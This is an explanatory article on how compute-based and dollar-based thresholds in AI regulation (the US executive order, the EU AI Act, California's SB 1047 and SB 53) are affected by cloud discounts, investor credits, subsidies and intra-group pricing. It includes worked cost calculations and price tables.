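# Compute and Spending Thresholds in AI Regulation When Discounts, Subsidies and Transfers Hide the Cost

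## What compute thresholds measure, and where money enters

A size threshold in AI law is a number that determines which developers must do certain things, such as report to a regulator, test a model for dangerous capabilities or protect it against theft. Developers below the threshold have lighter duties or none. The number may refer to computing operations, the cost of computing, or what a company spends or earns. The earliest thresholds, in a US executive order of 2023 and the EU's AI Act of 2024, were based only on operations. American lawmakers have since increasingly used thresholds based on money.

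That shift raises a problem because computing power rarely has a single price. A start-up with a cloud company among its investors may pay for chips with credits, and a laboratory inside a large corporate group may pay nothing. These arrangements do not change a count of operations, but they can change the dollar figure, so whoever drafts a threshold in dollars has to decide whose price applies.

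### Why lawmakers count computing

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using large amounts of data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, explains why the computing used in training appeals to regulators. As developers use more computing, a model's error rate falls along fairly smooth curves known as scaling laws, and its practical abilities tend to grow, though less predictably. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained, but its developer knows roughly how much computing the training will use, and a regulator can in principle check the figure afterwards.

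A compute threshold also serves as a rough test of a developer's size. Training a leading model costs millions of dollars and usually takes specialised hardware, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a separate rule about company size.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and that nested proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Both proxies are imprecise, and the problem gets worse over time. According to estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months, so capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Meanwhile, a dollar buys more operations every year, so the same threshold comes to cover cheaper projects by smaller developers. Adding a minimum cost can exclude those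 cheaper projects, but it does nothing about the capable models that fall below the threshold.

Subsidised computing also weakens the link between training compute and the developer's size. If an investor or a parent company supplies the chips, a very small company can train a very large model. The operation count is then a poor guide to what the developer can afford, though it is still some guide to what the model can do.

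### From chips and hours to operations

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Cloud companies usually rent out computing by the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a formula for converting chips and time into operations:

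C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that speed the developer achieves. One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, training compute is 370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23).

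On the same assumptions, one H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 5.6 million GPU-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips. The American figure of 10^26 would take ten times as long, nearly eight months on the same chips.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the model's design, again without using prices. For many large language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

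The formulas don't specify which computing to count. The final training run produces the released model. Research compute is much broader and includes all the computing used to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and models that are never released. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning.

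### The first two thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 applied the first of these thresholds. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks) (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model weights (the trained parameters), how they protected them and how the model performed in adversarial safety tests. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

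Under a separate duty, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total power. The duty applied to clusters in a single data centre with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running at half that capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days, so the hardware and model tests applied at a similar scale.

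Neither test included cost. This part of the order referred to payment only in a provision on foreign cloud customers, under which a reseller's records were to include the means and source of payment as evidence of identity. The order also had no rule on whether to count failed runs or synthetic data in the total. President Trump revoked it when he took office, before anyone had much occasion to test what counted.

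The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets its threshold ten times lower and gives it a different legal effect. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider, meaning whoever places the model on the market under its own name, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

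A provider may challenge the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission may designate a model that never reached 10^25. *Legal Considerations* notes that crossing the threshold is sufficient but not necessary for classification in the EU, whereas it was both under the interim test in the American order. A European developer just below the threshold therefore cannot be sure that its model will avoid classification.

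### What goes into the European total

The Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to add it up. Providers should generally count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computing for all 100.

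The exclusions are just as important for anyone comparing the count with a bill. Providers may leave out:

- model evaluations and adversarial testing that do not improve the model;
- exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards;
- the training of a parent model from which the new one learns by distillation, a technique for passing abilities from one model to another;
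- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

A hypothetical laboratory uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and fine-tuning, 2 × 10^24 to generate private training data and 3 × 10^25 on exploratory experiments. The AI Act counts only the first two, so the laboratory's cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold of 10^25. But its chips performed 4.1 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times as many, and somebody paid for all of them. The laboratory would therefore look much larger under a test based on spending than under the AI Act. Whether experiments should count became a separate dispute in early 2025.

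Reported compute figures can also be imprecise. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. A reported 8 × 10^24 is therefore compatible with a true value slightly above 10^25. Providers should make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, since they will already have allocated the chips, and should keep tracking the total afterwards.

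The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines' reading of the Act. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

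The threshold appears to have stayed the same through 2026 despite criticism. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, with only a handful believed to be above 10^26. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, even under pressure from experts and EU governments. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.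 The Commission could still change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act.

### The same count, whoever pays

Suppose two developers each use 56 million H100 GPU-hours, enough for 10^26 FLOP on the assumptions above. One pays an illustrative $2 an hour, or $112 million in total. The other uses credits from an investor and pays no cash. Both perform the same number of operations, so nothing in the second developer's supply contract can bring it below the compute threshold, and a regulator doesn't need to read the contract to apply that threshold.

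Applying a compute threshold does require knowing whose operations are being counted. The AI Act places the duties on the provider, wherever the chips are. Under the Commission's guidelines, if company A has company B develop a model and A then places it on the market, A is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. Later training by the provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model and adds to its compute total.

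An independent company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold (10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, 10^23 FLOP otherwise).

Which of these two rules applies could matter a lot within a corporate group. For example, one company might train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a sister company might add 2 × 10^24. If the sister acts on the first company's behalf, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model crosses the 10^25 threshold. If the sister counts as an independent modifier, its share is below a third and neither company reaches a threshold. Common ownership alone does not clearly decide which rule applies. The Commission assesses such questions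 case by case and suggests that control over the model's weights may be an important factor.

Checking the figures is harder still. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that existing regimes rely on numbers developers report themselves and have no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records are the nearest substitute, since they already show the type of chip and the hours used, and those hours stay the same when the price falls to zero. But each provider has records only for its own customers, and none cover hardware that a developer runs on its own premises, so there may be no outside supplier's invoice to compare with that developer's report.

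### Four measures and the prices behind them

Later laws and bills use four measures, sometimes in combination. The table shows what happens to each if a developer gets its computing at half price.

| Measure | What the law compares with the threshold | Effect of a half-price deal |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | FLOP used in training | None |
| Operations priced in money | The computing used, multiplied by a price | None at market prices; the figure halves at the contract price |
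| Total spending | What a developer spends on the activities the law lists | The figure falls, unless the law adds the discount back |
| Revenue | What a company earns in a year, with or without its affiliates | None |

California's vetoed SB 1047 of 2024 combined the number of computing operations with their price, and the state's SB 53 of 2025 combined it with revenue. The two middle rows depend on the cost basis, which is the rule for pricing computing. The price used may be the cash a developer pays, the price in its contract, the market price or the cost of hardware the developer owns.

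Those prices diverge for several reasons. A discount is a reduction from a supplier's usual price. A cloud credit lets its holder use a provider's computing without paying cash, and often comes as part of an investment. A subsidy here means government support that covers part of the cost. An internal transfer is computing that one part of a corporate group supplies to another, either free or at a price the group sets. An affiliate is a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

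Affiliates matter even where the price of computing is irrelevant. A subsidiary with no sales can train a large model on its parent's chips and stay below any revenue threshold, unless the law adds the parent's revenue to the subsidiary's.

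## How developers obtain compute for less than its market price

Large AI developers seldom pay a cloud company's advertised hourly rate. Some receive money from a cloud company and spend much of it on that company's computing. Others commit to years of purchases at a lower rate, use chips their parent company owns, or get computing from a government. The cash a developer pays can therefore range from the full market price to zero.

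### Investors who are also suppliers

In July 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Anthropic in 2023. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered all five companies to supply information about the three partnerships. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on internal company documents as well as public reporting. The table gives the publicly reported amounts.

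| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment linked to the latest $4 billion of investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The staff called this circular spending. The investor buys a share of the developer, which spends much of the money on the investor's cloud. On these figures, Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it risked little because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

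The staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although one of the companies had claimed publicly that it kept its investment decision separate. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

The amount counted toward a spending threshold can depend on whether an investor pays in cash or cloud credits. If an investor pays $1 billion in cash for shares and the developer spends all of it on the investor's cloud, a test based on cash would count the full amount. If the investor instead pays with $1 billion in cloud credits, the developer gets the same computing and gives up the same shares but spends no cash. A test based on accounting expense could still count the credits, because the developer's accounts may show an expense as it uses them.

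The commitments are also a poor measure of any one model's cost. Developers can spend the committed money on training, inference (answering users' prompts) or storage, according to the FTC staff.

Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute that OpenAI amortised over several years. Amortising spreads a cost over an asset's useful life, so the expense recorded in a given year can differ from what the company bought that year. OpenAI owned very little computing hardware at the time, so its spending is a fairly complete record of the computing it used, but it doesn't show what another customer would have paid for the same computing.

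In some cases there may be no comparable customer. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and in 2020 described it as the largest ever built in the public cloud. The advertised price of a small cluster is an unreliable guide to what such a machine would cost on the open market.

### Discounts and long commitments

Cloud companies also give discounts to customers they haven't invested in. The FTC staff calculated that Google publicly offered about 56% off certain AI machines for a three-year commitment. They also cited an industry guide that describes 6% as a reasonable discount for a customer committing to spend $1 million a year on Amazon Web Services.

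Some of the discounts that cloud companies gave their AI partners were significantly larger than certain advertised discounts. The exact rates are confidential, and the staff did not study what other large customers had negotiated privately, so it is unclear whether the partners received special treatment or the usual terms for buyers of their size.

The size of a discount depends on the price used for comparison. If the on-demand price of a chip is $6.80 an hour, a 56% discount for a three-year commitment lowers it to about $3. A customer paying $3 is getting 56% off the on-demand price but no discount from the standard three-year price. Anyone drafting a market-price rule has to choose between those prices or decide how to average them.

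When estimating training costs for *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) asked cloud companies for a few quotes and found that customers could often negotiate prices well below the published ones. They judged the three-year rate closest to what developers would actually be quoted, even for shorter contracts, and used it as their default. Their "cloud price" therefore already includes a large discount from the on-demand rate.

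A lower rate usually comes with obligations, as Anthropic's S-1 shows. Anthropic published the S-1, which a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, the company had promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. A week later, Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that an amended filing had raised the Google minimum to $121.3 billion.

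Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Mint's *Explained*, if Anthropic spends less than the minimum in its Amazon contract, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

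A discounted contract can cost more than the market price per hour used if the developer leaves some of the hours unused. For example, a developer that commits to 10 million GPU-hours at $2 each and uses only half of them still pays $20 million, or $4 per hour used. If the market price is $3, the contract rate understates the value of the compute, and the cash paid per hour used overstates it.

Amazon's funding also depends on Anthropic's computing capacity. Mint reports that Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each released when Anthropic reaches a specified capacity. Mint says Amazon has already invested $13 billion, with an option to invest another $20 billion, while Hindustan Times says it has invested about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more to come. Both add up to about $33 billion, so they may differ on whether one $5 billion instalment has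 been paid. Amazon's shares are non-voting and its stake cannot exceed 12%, which could matter under laws that count affiliates.

Developers can also defer payment. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes debt that covers the rent on Anthropic's chips, with interest added to the balance instead of paid in cash. At 9% a year, $100 million of rent deferred for five years grows to about $154 million. A test based on cash paid in the year of training might count none of that rent.

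Anthropic redacted the total of its computing commitments from its public IPO filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, so outsiders can't determine the full amount. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion in potential spending, while Reuters, using an earlier confidential version of the filing, reported at least $518 billion over a decade. The two estimates cover different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that either is wrong.

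Even very large discounts would make little difference to whether a developer as large as Anthropic meets a company-wide spending threshold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had paid only a tenth of that, it would still have spent about $1 billion in three months.

A per-model threshold is harder to apply to Anthropic because it runs its computing as one shared pool. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion spent in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. But Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the cost among training, research and serving customers.

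### Computing inside one group

A developer that belongs to a larger company may have no bill for compute to show a regulator. Google trained its early Gemini models on tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips it designs itself. At the time, customers could rent some of these chips through Google's cloud but could not buy them, so there was no purchase price to look up.

Google did not sell the TPU v4, introduced in 2021, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate a price for it. They put the manufacturing cost at about $2,200 per chip, which leaves out the cost of designing it. From the prices of comparable Nvidia chips, they estimated that a chip with the same performance would have sold for about $12,100, which includes Nvidia's profit margin. They used the geometric mean of the two figures, roughly $5,200.

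Google's records would presumably narrow that range, but they would not show which figure a threshold should use. Manufacturing cost, the price of an equivalent chip and the cloud rental rate are all defensible ways to value the same hour of computing. Tax authorities deal with similar questions when related companies trade with each other.

Meta also trains its models in data centres that it runs itself. If the same legal entity employs the researchers and owns the machines, there may be no internal sale, because one department is just using another's equipment. An internal sale is more likely in a group with several subsidiaries. xAI, which develops the Grok models, trained Grok 4 on its own Colossus cluster in Memphis and became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. A group like that can put its chips in one company and its researchers in another, then charge the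 researchers' company any price it likes for using the chips.

### The same training run at two prices

Cottier and colleagues compared the cost of owning hardware with the cost of renting it, using models released up to the end of 2023. Their owned-hardware method estimates how much value the chips lose during the final training run, then adds electricity. Because newer chips offer more performance for the same money, they assumed that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. The loss per hour is approximately

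hourly cost = V × 0.14 × ln 10 / 8,760

Here V is the chip's value when training starts, including its share of the server and network equipment, 0.14 is the yearly depreciation rate in orders of magnitude, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A chip worth $40,000 would cost about $1.47 an hour before electricity. Starting the run a year later on the same chip would lower the cost to about $1.07 an hour.

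The rental method multiplies chip-hours by a historical cloud price. Its estimates were on average about twice as high as those for owned hardware. Part of this gap is expected because cloud prices have to cover the provider's buildings, staff and profit, while the owned-hardware estimates leave out the data centre building and loan interest.

The next table compares the two methods for five models. The rental figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024), which used the same team's cloud estimates. Those for Grok 4 come from a later estimate by Epoch AI.

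| Model and developer | Owned hardware and electricity | Cloud rental | Rental divided by owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Meta) | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | 2.1 |
| BLOOM-176B (BigScience, a research collaboration) | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $40 million | $78 million | 2.0 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | $30 million | $191 million | 6.4 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $490 million | $490 million | 1.0 |

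The two models in this average differ widely. Gemini Ultra cost less than GPT-4 on owned hardware but far more at rental prices, largely because Google could make its own chips for much less than it would have cost to buy equivalents. Gemini Ultra would exceed a $100 million threshold at rental prices but fall well below it on owned hardware, while GPT-4 would fall below it on both measures.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's machines, so the $40 million is closer to an estimate of Microsoft's cost than of OpenAI's bill. It also covers only electricity and the hardware's depreciation during the run. Buying that hardware would have cost about $800 million, according to Cottier and colleagues. A law that counts the cost of owned hardware therefore needs to specify whether it means purchase price or depreciation, because the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware was about twenty times the $40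 million estimate.

These estimates are rough. The 90% interval for owned-hardware costs runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models trained on GPUs, and from 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. For GPT-4, the interval is $12 million to $160 million.

Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with costs reported by developers for only two models. Meta's training log for OPT-175B gives $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million, which is higher than both of their estimates for that model. For BLOOM, they attributed about $1.2 million of the project's total cost to the final run, which falls between their two estimates.

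Later, much larger figures raise doubts about the twofold gap. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100 GPU-hours to train Grok 4. At rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the run cost about $490 million, and an estimate based on depreciation and electricity had the same median. The calculation differs somewhat from the earlier one, and the GPU-hour figure relies partly on vague public statements by xAI. Still, the result suggests that laws should not assume a fixed ratio of two.

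Tom's Hardware reported that Stanford's 2025 index put the training cost of Meta's flagship model at $170 million. If that figure uses rental prices, as the 2024 edition did, the older ratio would put Meta's cost on its own hardware at about $85 million, and the newer ratio would leave it at $170 million. The most expensive training runs have since cost well over $170 million. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's owned-hardware estimates, shows the record cost rising roughly tenfold between GPT-4's release in 2023 and July 2026.

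### Public support

Governments pay for computing partly to help local firms and researchers, and partly to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe how a US export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide at short notice. They argue that most countries can't afford to train leading models alone, and recommend shared regional capacity among other measures.

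BLOOM is an early example of public support. BigScience trained it in 2022 on a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. The grant let the collaboration train a model as large as GPT-3 without buying compute, so its cash spending would have reflected almost none of the compute's value.

The EU now does something similar on a larger scale, giving start-ups and small companies free time on its public supercomputers for AI development. That time has no contract price, so any valuation would have to be based on the cost of the machine or what a commercial cloud would have charged.

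India's government pays up to 40% of approved users' computing costs under the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. A developer with the full subsidy pays $60 for every $100 that the supplier charges. A spending test would count $100 if it used the supplier's price, but $60 if it used the developer's own spending.

Several Chinese cities give companies vouchers to spend on computing. These work much like cloud credits, but they come from a public body with no stake in the developer. A city may cap the value of each voucher, so vouchers matter more to a start-up than to a large developer.

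Some Chinese provinces have offered data centres cheaper electricity. This lowers the operators' costs, so a developer renting compute from them may pay less without receiving a subsidy itself. Its invoice would look the same as if it had negotiated a discount.

Cheap power has a limited effect on the total cost, though. Cottier and colleagues estimate that energy made up an average of 9% of the owned-hardware cost of a training run, so halving the electricity price would cut that cost by 4% or 5%. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply a similar share. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, its 310 gigawatt-hours would cost between $25 million and $62 million, out of a total of $490 million. The share would be higher for less efficient chips.

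California may add another public source of compute. Its SB 53 provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud cluster meant to widen access to computing for research and innovation. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027 and the work depends on state funding, so CalCompute's likely hourly price is still unknown.

### One training run, four amounts

A hypothetical developer uses 40 million GPU-hours in one training run when the market price is $3 an hour. It negotiates a 30% discount, to $2.10 an hour, and pays half of the reduced bill with credits from an investor. For comparison, the last row of the table covers the case where the developer owns the chips, using the average ratio of two from Cottier and colleagues.

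| Cost basis | Calculation | Amount | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 40 million × $3 | $120 million | Yes |
| Contract price | 40 million × $2.10 | $84 million | No |
| Cash paid | Half of $84 million | $42 million | No |
| Owned hardware | $120 million ÷ 2 | $60 million | No |

This run exceeds the $100 million threshold only at the market price. A discount of more than about 17% would bring the contract price below the threshold, even without credits or an investor. The result for owned hardware is less certain, because Gemini Ultra's ratio would give about $19 million and Grok 4's would give the full $120 million.

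The cash figure also depends on the terms of the credits. In the table, a dollar of credit buys as much computing as a dollar of cash. If the provider instead redeems credits at the undiscounted $3 rate, $42 million of credits buys only 14 million hours, and the developer pays $54.6 million in cash for the other 26 million hours.

At the same prices, a run costs more than $100 million at the market price once it uses about 33 million GPU-hours, but it needs about 95 million to pass that threshold counting only cash. The choice of cost basis therefore matters only for runs between those sizes, or about 6 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP on the earlier assumptions about H100 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 56 million GPU-hours and cost $168 million at the market price, $118 million at the contract price, $84 million on owned hardware and $59 million in cash. A run the size of Grok 4's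 would cost more than $100 million on all four bases.

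## 2024: California's $100 million test at market prices

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amended versions before the legislature passed it in late August. The bill required anyone developing a "covered model" to write a safety plan and have a way to shut the model down before training it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

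Some of these duties applied before training, so a developer needed to know whether a planned model would count as a covered model. The definition therefore had to rely on an estimate.

### From one test to two

In spring 2024, the bill's definition of a covered model did not include a price. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or one that a developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Cost served only to explain the compute threshold. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, his office's press release put the cost of training such a system at over $100 million.

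The alternative test of similar performance could have covered much cheaper models. According to the blogger thezvi in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, it compared a model's performance with what 10^26 FLOP would have achieved in 2024. As algorithms improved, a small company could have reached that level with far less compute. It could then have claimed an exemption, but only after doing some work to give reasonable assurance that its model lacked hazardous capabilities.

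By June, the bill had dropped the performance test, and a covered model now needed both more than 10^26 FLOP and computing worth more than $100 million. Transformer's *Wiener* reported that the senator announced the change at an event while defending the bill against claims that it would hurt open-source developers. He said the bill was only about the "absolute largest models" and that he was not looking to cover start-ups. The law firm Covington also read the dollar test as a way to exclude models developed by small companies.

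Some supporters of the bill were unhappy with the change from "or" to "and". In thezvi's view, the old definition would have covered more models as algorithms improved, while the new one would cover fewer as computing became cheaper. The same post cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP already cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older chip. If the lower estimate was right, the $100 million threshold was already harder to reach than the compute threshold.

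But thezvi also expected the practical loss to be small, because the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model. And the new figure made it hard to argue that the bill threatened universities or small businesses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) used it to counter that argument, telling legislators that the requirements affected only models whose computing power cost over $100 million.

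### Whose price counts

The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), valued the computing at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", whatever the developer paid. The developer had to assess those prices reasonably. The test covered only computing, so salaries and the price of data didn't count.

A developer's own discount doesn't change its figure. If the average price is $3 an hour, a developer with a 50% discount still has to use $3. If the average includes negotiated contracts, though, large discounts lower the figure for every developer, including those that pay full price.

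Credits also don't affect the calculation, because an hour of computing counts at the market price even if an investor supplied it for free. A regulator wouldn't have to decide whether a dollar of credit is worth a dollar of cash, or whether the credits were really payment for shares in the developer.

A developer with its own chips has to value their use as if it had rented them. It therefore doesn't have to choose between purchase price, depreciation and manufacturing cost, and internal transfers don't affect the price. The resulting figure can be well above the developer's real cost, as the estimates for Gemini Ultra showed.

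SB 1047 would have treated state support like a private discount. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster that later reappeared in SB 53. A start-up training a model there at a reduced rate would still have had to calculate its training cost at cloud market prices. The bill applied only to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so it would not have covered a public agency training its own model, however much the training cost.

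Under this rule, a start-up with 20 employees and free computing worth $150 million would have met the $100 million threshold. The rule could leave out start-ups, as Wiener intended, only because few of them could get that much computing from anyone.

### The price of 10^26 operations

A developer could work out the cost with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (effective FLOP per second × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

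Suppose an H100 runs at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak speed. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million GPU-hours. The earlier examples assumed 50% of peak speed, which gives 56 million. The table shows the cost of 69 million GPU-hours at 2026 rates.

| Price per H100-hour | Kind of price | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $1.49 | Low marketplace offer | $103 million |
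| $2.35 | One-year contract, March | $163 million |
| $3.38 | Median on-demand price, August | $235 million |
| $5.19 | AWS reserved block, August | $360 million |
| $7.50 | Large cloud company, illustrative | $521 million |
| $12.29 | Azure eight-chip machine, September | $853 million |

The $5.19 is AWS's own price. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the H100 at $5.191 an hour in most US regions, for blocks of time that customers reserve and pay for in advance. The same chip costs $4.72 in London, Mumbai or Tokyo.

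The low and middle prices are less certain. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists $1.49 for Vast.ai, a marketplace where many small hosts rent out machines. But Narahari (2026), who writes for the competing marketplace Akash, found in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* that Vast.ai's prices started at about $1.73. Narahari also cites a median of $3.39 across 53 providers from the price tracker GetDeploying. That median is within a cent of the August figure in the table.

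The $7.50 figure is higher than AWS's on-demand price in September, which was about $6.88 by Narahari's count, but lower than the prices of Google (about $11) and Azure's larger machines (about $12). It is best treated as a round figure for the expensive end of the market.

The run costs more than $100 million at all six prices, though only slightly more at the lowest. At this speed, 10^26 FLOP costs exactly $100 million when the price is $1.44 an hour. Any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP therefore also passes the money test at higher prices, but the bill would not cover some of these models at lower ones.

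The result also depends on the chips' speed. A developer that reaches 50% of peak speed needs only 56 million hours, which cost $84 million at $1.49. Its model is trained with as many operations and presumably has the same abilities, but it falls outside the bill because its engineers used the chips more efficiently.

### Which market, and which chip

The bill gave no method for calculating the average price. A developer could have used prices from marketplaces, specialist GPU clouds or the largest cloud companies, and could have chosen California or worldwide rates. It would also have had to decide whether to weight every seller equally.

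The choice of average alone can change the answer a lot. Narahari lists eleven H100 rates, from $1.73 to $12.29, with a mean of about $5.45 and a median of $3.99. The same run costs $379 million at the mean and $277 million at the median. Weighting each price by the hours sold might be fairer, but it would require contract prices that cloud companies keep confidential.

Finishing a run of this size in 100 days would also take about 29,000 H100s connected by fast networks. A marketplace that rents out single machines, some of which the owner can reclaim at short notice, doesn't sell anything comparable. This is a good reason to exclude the $1.49 price, but the bill's wording didn't require developers to exclude it.

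Contract length is another gap. Narahari puts the discount from the on-demand median at about 28% for a one-year commitment and 49% for three years, which gives $2.44 and $1.73 an hour. At the three-year rate the run costs $120 million, or $97 million at the higher chip speed. A developer with efficient engineers could therefore have stayed below the threshold by using the three-year rate as the market price. That choice would not have been absurd, since Cottier and colleagues did the same.

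An independent price index could settle some of this. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly reference prices for the H100, A100 and B200, based on a weighted mean of rates across large clouds, smaller clouds and marketplaces, along with surveys of contract prices. Narahari reports that the H100 index stood near $2.82 an hour in April 2026. At that price, the run costs about $196 million. If a law named an index, the price would still depend on the weights its publisher chose, but every developer would use the same price.

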